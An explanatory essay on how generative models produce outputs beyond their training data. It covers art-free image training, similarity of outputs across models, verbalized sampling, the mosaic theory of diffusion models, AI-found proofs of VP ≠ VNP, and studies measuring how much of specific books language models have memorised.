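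These thresholds apply to a model's original training, in which a few hundred pictures are mixed with billions of others. Fine-tuning needs far fewer. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained an image generator on about 9 million photographs after filtering out pictures that seemed to contain art. They then fine-tuned a small add-on for each of 17 artists, using 9 to 50 paintings by each.

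Researchers measured how closely the results matched each artist's style. The photograph-trained model with its add-on scored 0.34, compared with 0.22 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 when the prompt named the artist, although Stable Diffusion's training set included an estimated 191 million pictures containing art. In a user study, 76.2% of participants thought the add-on's pictures matched the style better.

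A third method, StyleAligned, worked better with Stable Diffusion, which had trained on art, than with the photograph-trained model. StyleAligned transfers the style of a reference picture during generation, with no further training, so it resembles putting an example in the prompt. It scored 0.47 with Stable Diffusion and 0.22 with the photograph-trained model, and participants preferred the add-on to StyleAligned on Stable Diffusion 31.5% of the time. A single example therefore helped much more with a model that had already learned from art. Some of that advantage may come from the amount of training data, because Stable Diffusion trained on about 600 million images.

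The few-example result weakens the claim that a model needs a large body of art before it can imitate a style. The model still needed the artist's own paintings to learn the style, and it learned what rivers, faces and trees look like from millions of photographs. Ren and colleagues estimated which training pictures most influenced some of the outputs. For a picture in the style of Picasso, the top five were all paintings from the fine-tuning set, while for Matisse and Lichtenstein they were photographs. Each add-on provides one style, whereas Stable Diffusion's users can prompt for many by name. The photograph-trained model would need many add-ons to match that range, so it would still draw on a lot of art, but in small batches that artists could agree to.

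"Art-free" is also an approximation. In a hand check of 10,000 filtered pictures, the researchers found about 70 that still contained some art, mainly sculptures, logos and installations. At that rate, the full set of 9 million would contain about 65,000. The sample included no paintings, but the full set could still contain a couple of thousand. Photographers also make artistic choices about framing and light, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. An earlier proof of concept, *Inventing art styles with no artistic training data* (2023), produced painting styles with no human art in its data, using natural images and the constraints of the medium.

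Both image studies rely on Stable Diffusion versions from 2022, so the exact numbers may not carry over to current generators.

### How alike are different models' answers?

A model that imitates well on request may still give everyone the same answer to an open question. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested this with 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. They collected 50 answers to each from 25 models and compared them using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Two texts with the same meaning have a similarity score close to 1.

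Jiang and colleagues found that in 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked to describe a line of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river. If these findings are right, much of a model's range is lost before a user writes a prompt. The paper doesn't settle why, but it lists training data, feedback from raters and contamination by other models' outputs among the possible causes.

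Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, accept that the answers are concentrated but dispute how much this shows. In their own collection of 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models, 80.5% compared it to a river. The others included a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher. The researchers' main objection is that the original paper used the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts, about 0.11, as its reference. But two answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically score 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs score above 0.8, compared with about 61% of the pairs in one of the original tests. So the excess similarity is real, but it is two- or threefold, far less than the comparison with unrelated prompts suggests. The revised *Artificial Hivemind*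 describes that reference as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

Neither team has a human baseline for its results. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may be reproducing human habits accurately. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that language models wrote most of the submissions.

### What a better prompt can recover

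Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, offer an explanation of the sameness that leaves room for prompting. They start from the base model, which is a language model before fine-tuning and feedback. When people rate answers, they tend to favour familiar ones. In 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct, the answer that a base model found more probable tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. Training on such ratings then sharpens the model's preferences:

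p_final(y | x) ∝ p_base(y | x)^γ × exp(r(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Here r is the real quality of answer y to prompt x, α is how strongly raters prefer familiar answers, and β controls how closely training keeps the model to its base version. If several answers are equally good, the quality term cancels, and each answer's final probability is proportional to its base probability raised to the power γ. Suppose the base model gives the river 60%, a thief 30% and a weaver 10%. If α equals β, γ is 2 and the final model gives them 78%, 20% and 2%. Among equally good answers, this has the same effect as halving the temperature.

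On this account the rarer answers are still in the model, and the right prompt might reach them. Zhang and colleagues prompt a model for five answers at once, each with its probability. They reason that a request for one joke gets the most typical joke, while a request for a spread of jokes gets a typical spread. They tested this on Tulu 3, a model whose developers released versions from each stage of training. On a poetry task, the base model had a diversity score of 45.4%. After a stage of training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the score was 10.8% with an ordinary prompt and about 30% with the new one, or about 24% and 67% of the base model's score.

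Most of this benefit may come from asking for several answers, with or without probabilities. On a scale from 1 to 4, people rated the variety of the jokes at 1.83 for ordinary prompts, 2.93 for a plain request for a list and 3.01 for a list with probabilities. Poems and stories gained more from the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that asking for probabilities did about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the answers at once. With up to 50 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 89.8% of the possibilities after a plain request and 84.3% when it also had to give probabilities.

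*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested a model with instructions to vary its answers in stated proportions. The model still gave the same answer in over 94% of separate calls, and changing the instructions only changed which answer that was. It's probably better to have the model write out the options and let an ordinary program draw from them.

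Rewording a request also helps, but how much depends on the measure. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one embedding-based measure of variety more than tripled. Among the answers they could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. *Inducing Sustained Creativity LLM* instead proposes changing the sampling step to steer a model towards less common but still meaningful text.

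All of these methods depend on what the model learned in training. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude to list US states with probabilities, the probabilities, averaged over ten lists, came close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. This supports the idea that prompting can uncover hidden range, but it also suggests that the range came from the training data.

### New data can narrow a model

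Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked the variety of outputs through the training of Olmo 3, a family of models with public data and saved versions from each stage. Fine-tuning on 2.3 million examples written by two other models removed 62% of the base model's variety of meaning. The developers then fine-tuned the model on examples from a wider mix of sources, and it regained a median of 40% of what it had lost. Later stages of training erased this gain, leaving 34% of the original variety, slightly less than the 38% left after the first fine-tuning.

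Some of this loss is useful, because part of the variety was wrong answers. A version trained only on automatically checked rewards, without the examples, kept 93% of the variety but got only 50% to 61% of school maths problems right on the first try, compared with 93% for the model that learned from two teachers. In creative writing, the fine-tuned models' stories beat the base model's more than 97% of the time but were far more alike. Readers' preference for a model's writing, which Chakrabarty and colleagues measured, can therefore increase even as its range narrows.

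Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use cannot by themselves fix the loss of variety. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because they switched off the models' written reasoning and found no recovery, but didn't try prompts that ask for several answers, the method that gave Zhang and colleagues their gains. Even those prompts recovered only two thirds of Tulu's original variety.

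In a small comparison, *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) tested how fine-tuning and prompting affect the variety of a model's answers to a 193-question survey. It compared OpinionGPT, which has separate modules fine-tuned for groups such as Germans or older people, with prompts that told a model to answer as a member of the group. Without either method, the model gave the same answer every time to 10 questions. Averaged across ten groups, that number was 9.8 with the prompts and 2.5 with the fine-tuned modules. The difference is only about seven questions, and varied answers aren't necessarily accurate. But the finding fits the Olmo results if the variety of the new data is what matters, since text from many people widened a model's answers and text from two other models narrowed them.

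## How do models make things that are not in their training data?

Varied training data can widen a model's range, but it doesn't explain how a model produces a picture or an argument that none of the data contains. A diffusion model that met its training objective perfectly could only reproduce its training pictures, so anything new in its output arises because it doesn't meet that objective perfectly. Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, work out how convolutional networks depart from the objective and why the results still look sensible.

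### Why a perfect diffusion model would only copy

The noising process dims a picture and adds static. Generation reverses this, and each step requires a direction in which to change the noisy picture to make it more like the training data. This direction is called the score. A network that has learned to remove noise also provides the score, which is the difference between its estimate of the clean picture and the noisy picture, adjusted for the amount of noise.

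For a finite set of training pictures, the ideal score has an exact formula:

s(z) = 1/(1 − a) × Σᵢ wᵢ × (√a·dᵢ − z)

wᵢ = exp(−‖z − √a·dᵢ‖² / 2(1 − a)) ÷ Σⱼ exp(−‖z − √a·dⱼ‖² / 2(1 − a))

Here z is the noisy picture and dᵢ is the i-th training picture. The number a measures how much of the original signal is left, from 1 for a clean picture to 0 for pure static. The bracket (√a·dᵢ − z) is the change that would turn the noisy picture into training picture i, dimmed to match the current noise level. The weight wᵢ is the probability that the noisy picture started out as training picture i. It is larger when the two are closer, and the weights add up to 1. The formula adds up these changes over every training picture, weighted by wᵢ, and multiplies the total by 1/(1 − a), which grows as the noise fades.

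Suppose there are two training pictures of one pixel each, one white (+1) and one black (−1), and the noisy pixel is at 0.3. Early in generation, when a = 0.1, the weights are 55% for white and 45% for black, so the combined pull is towards a grey almost halfway between them. Late in generation, when a = 0.9, the weight for white at 0.3 is 99.7%. Each step towards a training picture also raises that picture's weight, which strengthens the pull towards it. By the end, the static has turned into one exact training picture.

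### A mosaic of patches

Many diffusion models use convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture and apply the same weights at every position. Kamb and Ganguli identify two properties of these networks that keep them from reaching the ideal score. The first is locality, which means that the change to a pixel depends only on the pixels around it. The second is translation equivariance, which means that if the input shifts left, the output shifts left by the same amount, so the network can't treat one position differently from another.

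They then worked out the best score a network with these limits could have, and what it would generate.

| Limits on the network | What it would generate |
|---|---|
| None | Exact training pictures |
| Translation equivariance only | Training pictures, possibly shifted |
| Locality only | Mosaics in which each patch comes from the same place in some training picture |
| Both | Mosaics in which each patch comes from any place in any training picture |

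With both limits, the formula for the change at pixel u looks almost the same as before:

s(z) at u = 1/(1 − a) × Σₚ wₚ × (√a·p₀ − z at u)

Now p runs over every patch of every training picture, and p₀ is the pixel at the centre of the patch. The weight wₚ compares the patch only with the part of the noisy picture around u. The feedback loop now works separately in each neighbourhood, so different corners of the picture can settle on patches from different photographs. Kamb and Ganguli proved that when the process converges, each pixel has exactly the value at the centre of the training patch that best matches its surroundings.

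The simplest example has only two training pictures, one all black and one all white. An ideal model could produce only those two. A model that looks at 3 × 3 neighbourhoods can produce any black-and-white picture in which every pixel has the majority colour of its neighbourhood. Stripes two pixels wide satisfy this rule, because six of the nine pixels in each neighbourhood share the colour of the central one, but a lone black pixel on white does not. The striped pictures are not in the training data, although every pixel in them has a colour from it.

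If a picture has 16 patches and each can come from any of 1,000 training pictures, there are 1,000¹⁶, or 10⁴⁸, possible mosaics. If a patch can also come from any of the 16 positions, the number rises to about 10⁶⁷. Far fewer are possible in practice, because the neighbourhoods overlap and neighbouring patches must agree. For example, a patch with the left half of an eye needs a neighbour that continues the eye. If agreement left only 10 of the 1,000 choices for each patch after the first, there would still be 10¹⁸ mosaics.

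Patches that are far apart can't affect each other directly in a single step, but influence can spread through the patches between them over many steps. Neogi and Iqbal (2026), in *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory*, found that, in small convolutional models, the statistical link between two distant points grows roughly as a simple equation for random drift predicts.

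### How well the mosaic theory fits

Kamb and Ganguli trained two kinds of convolutional network on four collections of tiny pictures: handwritten digits, clothes, everyday objects and animals, and celebrities' faces. They gave the same starting static to a trained network and to their formula, which needs no training, and compared the results. The only thing they had to take from the trained networks was the patch size, which starts large and shrinks as the picture sharpens. They measured agreement with r², which is 1 when the formula predicts the network's pixels perfectly.

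The median r² was between 0.94 and 0.96 for the best-matching network on each collection, and between 0.89 and 0.96 across all the networks and collections. This is much stronger evidence than a general resemblance, because the formula predicts which particular picture a network will make from a particular starting image of static. It also reproduces mistakes that some of the networks made, such as trousers with three legs and shirts with three arms. In the last stages of generation, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture can start to become a leg without any information about how many legs there are already.

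The critics who call generated images collages have a better case for these small models than Sag's account of the skateboarding beagle suggests. If the mosaic theory is right, a small convolutional model builds its pictures out of pieces of training pictures. The pieces are large at first, when they determine the layout, and only a few pixels wide by the end.

The mosaic theory fits much less well once a network has attention, a mechanism that lets each part of a picture depend on every other part. On 100 pictures from a ready-made network with attention, the theory's median r² was 0.77. The formula for the ideal score, which only copies training pictures, is wrong about what the network does but still scored 0.48 on the same pictures, probably because getting the light and dark areas roughly right raises r² a lot. The 0.77 may therefore overstate how much of the pictures' content the theory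 explains.

Kamb and Ganguli sorted these pictures roughly into three groups. Some were incoherent and closely resembled the predicted mosaic. Others were coherent but looked little like it. In the largest group, the network seemed to have made a coherent object from the mosaic, often by sharpening a foreground shape and smoothing the background. The theory doesn't explain how attention does this, which matters because users want a picture of a whole dog more than a collection of dog-like patches. Large commercial generators also rely heavily on attention, follow text prompts and make much bigger pictures, so the theory can't yet explain how one of them makes a picture of Darth Vader on a bicycle.

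### From pixels to symbols

*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (Bechara, Neogi and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to data made of separate symbols, such as text. In its main model, noise replaces symbols at random and the network learns to recover the originals. The ideal network would again copy its training data, giving each example a weight that shrinks exponentially with the number of symbols in which it differs from the noisy input. In the paper's test, more than 98.8% of the symbols in each output matched the nearest training example. If the network is limited by locality and translation equivariance, the same weighting applies to patches, and the model produces mosaics.

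The test used pictures whose pixels had only two, four or eight possible values, not language. With eight values, the trained network's most probable choice matched the formula's 92% of the time for 3 × 3 patches but only 82% for 7 × 7 patches. The match was worse for larger patches because there are about 10⁴⁴ possible 7 × 7 patches, compared with 8⁹, or about 134 million, possible 3 × 3 patches. Five thousand training pictures can't contain a close match for most 7 × 7 patches, so the formula relies on poor matches, while the network does something else.

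This problem would be far worse for language, because a language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more and its attention can span hundreds of pages. Bechara and colleagues leave attention to future work, so the extension shows that mosaics don't depend on smoothly varying colours, but it doesn't show that language models make them.

### How much data, and how long the training runs

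Locality can't be the only reason models don't copy, because the same network can copy or not depending on how much data it was trained on. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, split a collection of face photographs into two sets with no pictures in common, trained one network on each, and started both from the same static.

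When two networks were each trained on their own set of between 1 and 100 pictures of faces, each reproduced pictures from its set. With 1,000 pictures in each set, the outputs resembled a training picture with some distortions. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces that no longer resembled anyone in either set.

The mosaic theory can explain this result, even though the two networks build their mosaics from different photographs, because two large sets of photographs probably contain nearly the same small patches. A picture of 32 × 32 pixels has 1,024 overlapping patches, one around each pixel, so 100,000 such pictures contain about 100 million patches.

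In the experiment, the generated face depended on what the training photographs had in common and hardly at all on any one of them. Removing any one photograph, or even replacing all 100,000 with different ones from the same collection of celebrity faces, would have changed the face very little. But a network trained only on photographs of bedrooms would not have produced it.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues think 100,000 pictures are enough because of the network's design. There are so many possible pictures that a method with no built-in bias towards certain kinds would need vastly more examples. The team found that its networks tend to represent pictures as wavy patterns that follow outlines and fill in smooth areas, which suits photographs well. The networks partly did this even on artificial pictures for which other patterns would have worked better, which suggests that the bias comes from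 the network and not from the data. Other designs have other biases. According to *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025), diffusion models built on transformers, which rely on attention, don't seem to share this one.

A different explanation, from Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, is that training normally stops before copying begins. They trained networks with about 4 million weights on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale pictures of faces. They counted an output as memorised if its distance to the nearest training picture was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. Picture quality stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the number of pictures. Memorisation began after about 300 steps per training picture, so it started later when there were more pictures.

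With 1,000 training pictures, therefore, the network makes good new faces from about step 100,000 and copies from about step 300,000. With 10,000 pictures, copying starts at about step 3 million. With roughly 330 pictures, good faces and copies start at the same step, and with fewer the network starts copying before its pictures are good. With all 32,768 pictures, the network's error on new faces was still close to its error on the training faces after 11 million steps.

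Larger sets take longer to memorise even when each picture comes up as often as it would in a smaller set. Bonnaire and colleagues found this by using every picture at every training step. They explain that the ideal score has a broad, smooth shape that is nearly the same for any large sample of faces, and fine, jagged detail that depends on the particular pictures. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions first, and the jagged part takes longer to learn as the number of pictures grows.

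The three groups' explanations are more compatible than they seem. Bonnaire and colleagues note that the shift from copying to new pictures appears even in networks with the built-in limits other researchers have proposed, so they think those limits aren't the main cause. But they also find that a network of a given size can't memorise its training data once there is enough of it, however long training runs. Kamb and Ganguli's description of what a trained network computes could hold even if the network was able to learn something else. One of their two designs can, in principle, use the whole picture at once. It might fit the local formula partly because its training stopped before it learned to use distant pixels, although neither paper tests this.

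These experiments used small pictures of faces and networks of 1 to 16 million weights. Bonnaire and colleagues also used a simpler training algorithm than most developers do, although the same two times appeared with the usual algorithm, after far fewer steps. Real collections can repeat a photograph hundreds of times, and the number of different pictures is then a poor guide to how quickly the network will memorise that one. Researchers have found copies in the output of released generators such as Stable Diffusion.

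### Learning from checked answers

A language model that fitted its training text perfectly would have a similar problem. Any long passage that appears only once in the data has only one continuation there, so the model would reproduce that continuation. But for some tasks a program can check whether an answer is right, so language models can also learn from something other than existing text.

Training on checked answers works roughly as follows. The model makes many attempts at a problem, and a program runs the code against tests, compares the final number with the known answer, or checks each step of a proof. The training program adjusts the weights to make the steps in successful attempts more probable, then repeats the process with new problems. The model learns from its own text, which may include a method that nobody had written down before. Developers choose the problems and the checks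 but don't have to supply the solutions.

A developer can also use the checker in a search, without changing the weights. The model proposes steps, the checker rejects the bad ones, and the model builds on the rest. Choosing the best of n attempts adds at most log₂ n bits, which is why 624 prompts were such an inefficient way for Jason Allen to control a picture. A search can add more because it selects at every step. Suppose a proof needs 50 steps, and the model has a one in 1,000 chance of getting each one right. It would need about 10¹⁵⁰ attempts to get the whole proof right at once. If the checker tests each step before the model moves on, the model needs about 50,000 attempts at single steps on average, and the selection adds about 500 bits.

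Real searches are harder than this. A checker can confirm that an intermediate result is true, but not that it is a useful step towards the final one. The model has to estimate that, and it learned to do so partly from mathematics that people wrote. Without that learning, a search would rarely produce even valid steps, just as a program that typed random characters into a proof checker would almost never produce even a short valid proof.

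### A proof that nobody had written

It is hard to be sure that a generated picture has no close match in the training data. An open mathematical problem is a cleaner test, because if nobody has a proof, the training data can't contain one. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in the late 1970s. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains it in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity.

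The conjecture concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid, or matrix. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n × n matrix, both add up all the products of n numbers, one from each row and column, but half the products in the determinant have a minus sign. A 20 × 20 matrix has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of these products, but a standard shortcut gives the determinant in a few thousand operations. The shortcut works because of the minus signs, and nobody has found a comparable one for the permanent.

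VP is, roughly, the class of formulas that a program can calculate with a number of additions and multiplications that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³. The determinant is in VP. VNP contains VP and consists of sums of up to exponentially many values of VP formulas. The permanent is one of the hardest formulas in VNP, and if it were in VP, the two classes would be the same.

Anthropic's paper proves that calculating the permanent takes at least 2^(a(log n)^(4/3)) operations for some constant a. This bound eventually exceeds any fixed power of n, because n^c equals 2^(c log n) and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows c log n for any fixed c. The bound is still far below the roughly 2ⁿ operations that the best known method takes, but it was a large advance. According to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese technology article, nobody had proved a lower bound for the permanent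 better than about n² log n in more than forty years.

张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports that an internal version of Claude found Anthropic's proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into code for Lean. Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that checking the proofs in Lean certifies them well beyond what mathematicians normally expect of a journal article.

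The parts of the proof have a long history. Fortnow says it uses a variant of an existing tool, Strassen's asymptotic spectrum, to split the problem into two cases. A standard argument about matrix rank handles one case, and diagonalisation handles the other. Diagonalisation means constructing something that differs from every item on a list in at least one place. Georg Cantor used it in the 19th century to show that no list can contain all the real numbers, and Aaronson calls it "the oldest trick in the book". OpenAI's proof also ends with a diagonalisation.

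The combination was new, however, and specialists had been working on a different approach. The best-known research programme on this problem, geometric complexity theory, uses algebraic geometry and the mathematics of symmetry, and neither company's proof follows it. Tom Gur, a Cambridge researcher quoted by 张, thinks the results go far beyond the techniques mathematicians previously had. Diagonalisation was easy to find, since Fortnow had published a survey of it in 2000, but no one knew how to make it work on this problem.

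Lean would reject a text that only copied the style of a proof, so this proof isn't a remix of sentences. It does rest on mathematics that the model learned from people's writing. A model can also pick up a decisive idea from unpublished work, and people dispute whether this happened with OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

Other recent proofs seem to vary in how much they add. Henry Yuen proved a weaker version of a theorem about quantum games in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he writes that OpenAI's proof of the stronger version starts where his 2016 paper stopped. It then uses techniques that experts in two other fields probably know between them. OpenAI's proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems, seems to add much more. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson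 (2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who spent years on the conjecture, as saying that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", a way of encoding information that resembles neither of the usual ones.

OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems in October 2026, and according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), these were under 10% of the problems it had tried. If the answers had been in the training data, we would expect the success rate to depend mostly on how well the model could recall them. A high failure rate fits better with a search that sometimes succeeds, although it doesn't rule out that some of the 372 solutions were easy to assemble from published results.

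Experts disagree about how far models can go beyond their training data. Three weeks before the VP ≠ VNP proofs, Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the more famous problem of P versus NP needs "new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own". After the proofs, Fortnow still considered P versus NP far out of reach for people and machines. Aaronson thinks a proof could come next week or in a year and doesn't claim to know which. Aaronson had already used the critics' slogan "stochastic parrots" ironically in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after Anthropic's models proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean.

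### Where the claim about training data still holds

The claim that a model's range comes from its training data holds best for the small image models, where the data supply the parts almost pixel by pixel. But the network's design determines which parts can go together, and the amount of training determines whether the result is new. The same photographs would produce shifted copies in one design and mosaics in another, so the data alone don't determine the range.

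Checking shows which of the many plausible combinations actually work. Neither the data nor the design contains that information. This is true even of a proof checker. Every theorem already follows from the axioms, which are in textbooks, but nobody had written down that this particular chain of steps proves VP ≠ VNP, and a model that had only learned to predict likely text had no reliable way to tell it from thousands of chains that fail. The new information is easier to see when the check is a laboratory experiment or a program's running time, because the result comes from measuring the world.

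Stories and paintings have no automatic checker like Lean. The closest substitute is human ratings, and training on them tends to push a model towards familiar answers. It is therefore much harder to rebut the claim that a model's range comes from its training data for novels and pictures than for proofs.

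## How much text do language models memorise?

Language models fit their training text only partly, so they can repeat only some of it word for word. The share is small on average, but for a single book it can be almost nothing or almost everything, and the two sides in a copyright dispute tend to quote whichever figure suits them. The measured share also depends on what an experimenter counts as a copy.

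### The 50-token test

The usual test starts with a passage of 100 tokens from the training data. The experimenter gives the model the first 50 and compares its next 50 with the real ones. If they match exactly, the passage counts as extracted. Repeating this with many passages gives an extraction rate. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the most common method in research and in the reports that developers publish with new models.

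The fifty-token requirement, about 37 words of English, is meant to rule out chance matches. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured how likely chance matches are. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, on books that came out after its training data ended. One was Emily Henry's *Great Big Beautiful Life*, which they split into about 62,000 overlapping passages. Excluding the copyright notice and popular quotations, only one passage had at least a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of being reproduced exactly.

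A model that gives each correct token a probability of about 48% has a chance of about 0.48⁵⁰, or 10⁻¹⁶, of producing a particular 50-token passage. At the same rate, it would produce a particular five-word phrase, or about seven tokens, once in 170 tries. A 50-token match is therefore very strong evidence of memorisation, while a five-word match is weak evidence, especially if the experimenter generates hundreds of answers and looks for any match.

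Even a long match doesn't show which copy of the text the model learned from. Microsoft's Phi 4 was not trained on whole copyrighted books, but Cooper and colleagues extracted four short passages of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* from it. All four were famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and a line from Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention. Phi 4 had presumably learned them from other sources.

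### Probabilities instead of attempts

In the ordinary version of the test, the model always outputs its most probable token. One wrong token makes the attempt fail, even if the model has memorised nearly all of the passage. Suppose a model gives 49 of the 50 correct tokens a probability of 99% each, but gives the remaining one 40% and a wrong token 60%. Always choosing the most probable token produces the wrong one every time, so the test counts the passage as not extracted. Random sampling would reproduce the passage with a probability of 0.4 × 0.99⁴⁹, or about 24%.

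Cooper and colleagues therefore calculated this probability directly. They fed the model the real text, recorded the probability it gave each correct next token, and multiplied the 50 probabilities together. They counted a passage as extracted if the result was at least 0.1%, or one success in 1,000 tries. To reach that threshold, a model must give the correct tokens an average probability of about 87%, far above the 48% for the highest-scoring passage in the unseen novel. The threshold is deliberately strict, so the method probably misses some memorised text.

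The amount of memorised text a study finds depends heavily on its method. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that the ordinary test extracted 7.24% of the passages in *The Great Gatsby* from the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2, while the probability method extracted 20.91%. Both figures include only exact matches, so a passage with one changed comma would not count.

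The probability method requires the probabilities the model assigns to chosen text. Researchers can get these from open-weight models, which anyone can download, but generally not from commercial chatbots.

### Why some passages stick

In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of memorised passages of training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They later found that extraction rates rise with the number of times a passage appears in the training data, the size of the model and the length of the prompt.

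Repetition makes memorisation more likely because training reduces the model's total prediction error, measured in bits, across all its data. Suppose storing the details of a passage takes 200 bits of a network's limited capacity. If the passage appears once, storing it reduces the total error by 200 bits. If it appears 1,000 times, the same storage reduces the error by 200,000 bits. This is why developers remove repeated copies from training data, though removing every quotation of a popular novel is much harder. A larger network has more capacity, so it can store passages that appear less often.

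A longer prompt can extract more of the text already stored in a model's weights. Cooper and colleagues extracted about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. The gains eventually level off. They could not extract some passages of *We Were Eight Years in Power* at any prompt length, although the model had memorised most of the book.

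Passages from *Beloved* also show the effect of repetition. The seven largest models in the study, from several companies, had all memorised the same two passages, both of which contain famous lines that appear all over the internet.

### What fits in 70 billion weights

A model can't memorise everything it was trained on, because there isn't room. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) estimates how much a model can memorise. It separates what a model contains about its particular dataset from what it has learned about the general process that produced the data, then eliminates the general part so that only memorisation is left. Across hundreds of models, the limit was about 3.6 bits per weight.

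Meta trained Llama 3.1 70B on about 15 trillion tokens. If the estimate holds for a model of that size:

70 billion weights × 3.6 bits = 252 billion bits

252 billion bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.017 bits per token

That is one bit for every 60 tokens. The largest model Morris and colleagues trained had 1.5 billion weights, so their estimate may not hold for one nearly 50 times larger, but the conclusion doesn't depend on that estimate. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits. Even if all 16 held memorised text, the model would store only about 0.075 bits per token.

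A single book would take up very little of this capacity. The first Harry Potter novel has about 77,000 words, or a little over 100,000 tokens. If general knowledge of English leaves 4 bits of surprise per token, the invented figure used earlier, storing the whole novel would take about 410,000 bits. That is the capacity of about 114,000 weights, or one in every 600,000 of the model's weights.

Books3 is a collection of about 200,000 pirated books that Meta used to train its Llama models. If the average book has 100,000 tokens, then by the same arithmetic all of Books3 would take about 80 billion bits, or roughly a third of the model's capacity. A model that used that much capacity on those books would presumably be worse at everything else, so training is unlikely to produce one. But the argument that a model is too small to contain its training data applies only to the data as a whole,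 and doesn't show that any particular book is missing.

Morris and colleagues also found that models memorise until their capacity is full. With still more data, they memorise less about particular examples and generalise better. Similarly, the face-generating networks made new faces once there were too many photographs to store.

### A blurry JPEG with sharp patches

In a *New Yorker* essay of February 2023, Ted Chiang illustrated this shortage of room by comparing ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG. A JPEG file is small because it throws away some of a picture's detail, and the program that displays it fills the gaps with approximations. Chiang argued that ChatGPT similarly keeps much of the information on the web but not the exact words, so someone who asks for a particular passage gets an approximation in fluent English. He compared its false statements to smudges in the picture. He also thought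 the rewording makes the program look more intelligent than it is, because people associate paraphrase with understanding.

The comparison to a JPEG fits the training data as a whole, because with a sixtieth of a bit per token, a model has to discard nearly all of the exact wording. But the comparison is misleading about famous texts. A JPEG loses detail across the whole picture, whereas a language model can keep some passages perfectly and almost nothing of others.

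### One model and two hundred books

Cooper and colleagues looked for the sharp patches by running the probability test on overlapping windows through whole books. For each book, they measured coverage, the share of its characters that fell inside at least one extracted passage. They tested 200 books from Books3 on 14 open-weight models, in over 3,000 experiments.

On average, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of the passages in Books3. But it had memorised all of George Orwell's *1984* and about 96% of the first Harry Potter novel, compared with under 0.4% of *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

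The table shows the share of the Harry Potter novel reproduced by each of three models trained on Books3. Each column counts only passages that the model generates with at least the stated probability.

| Model | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

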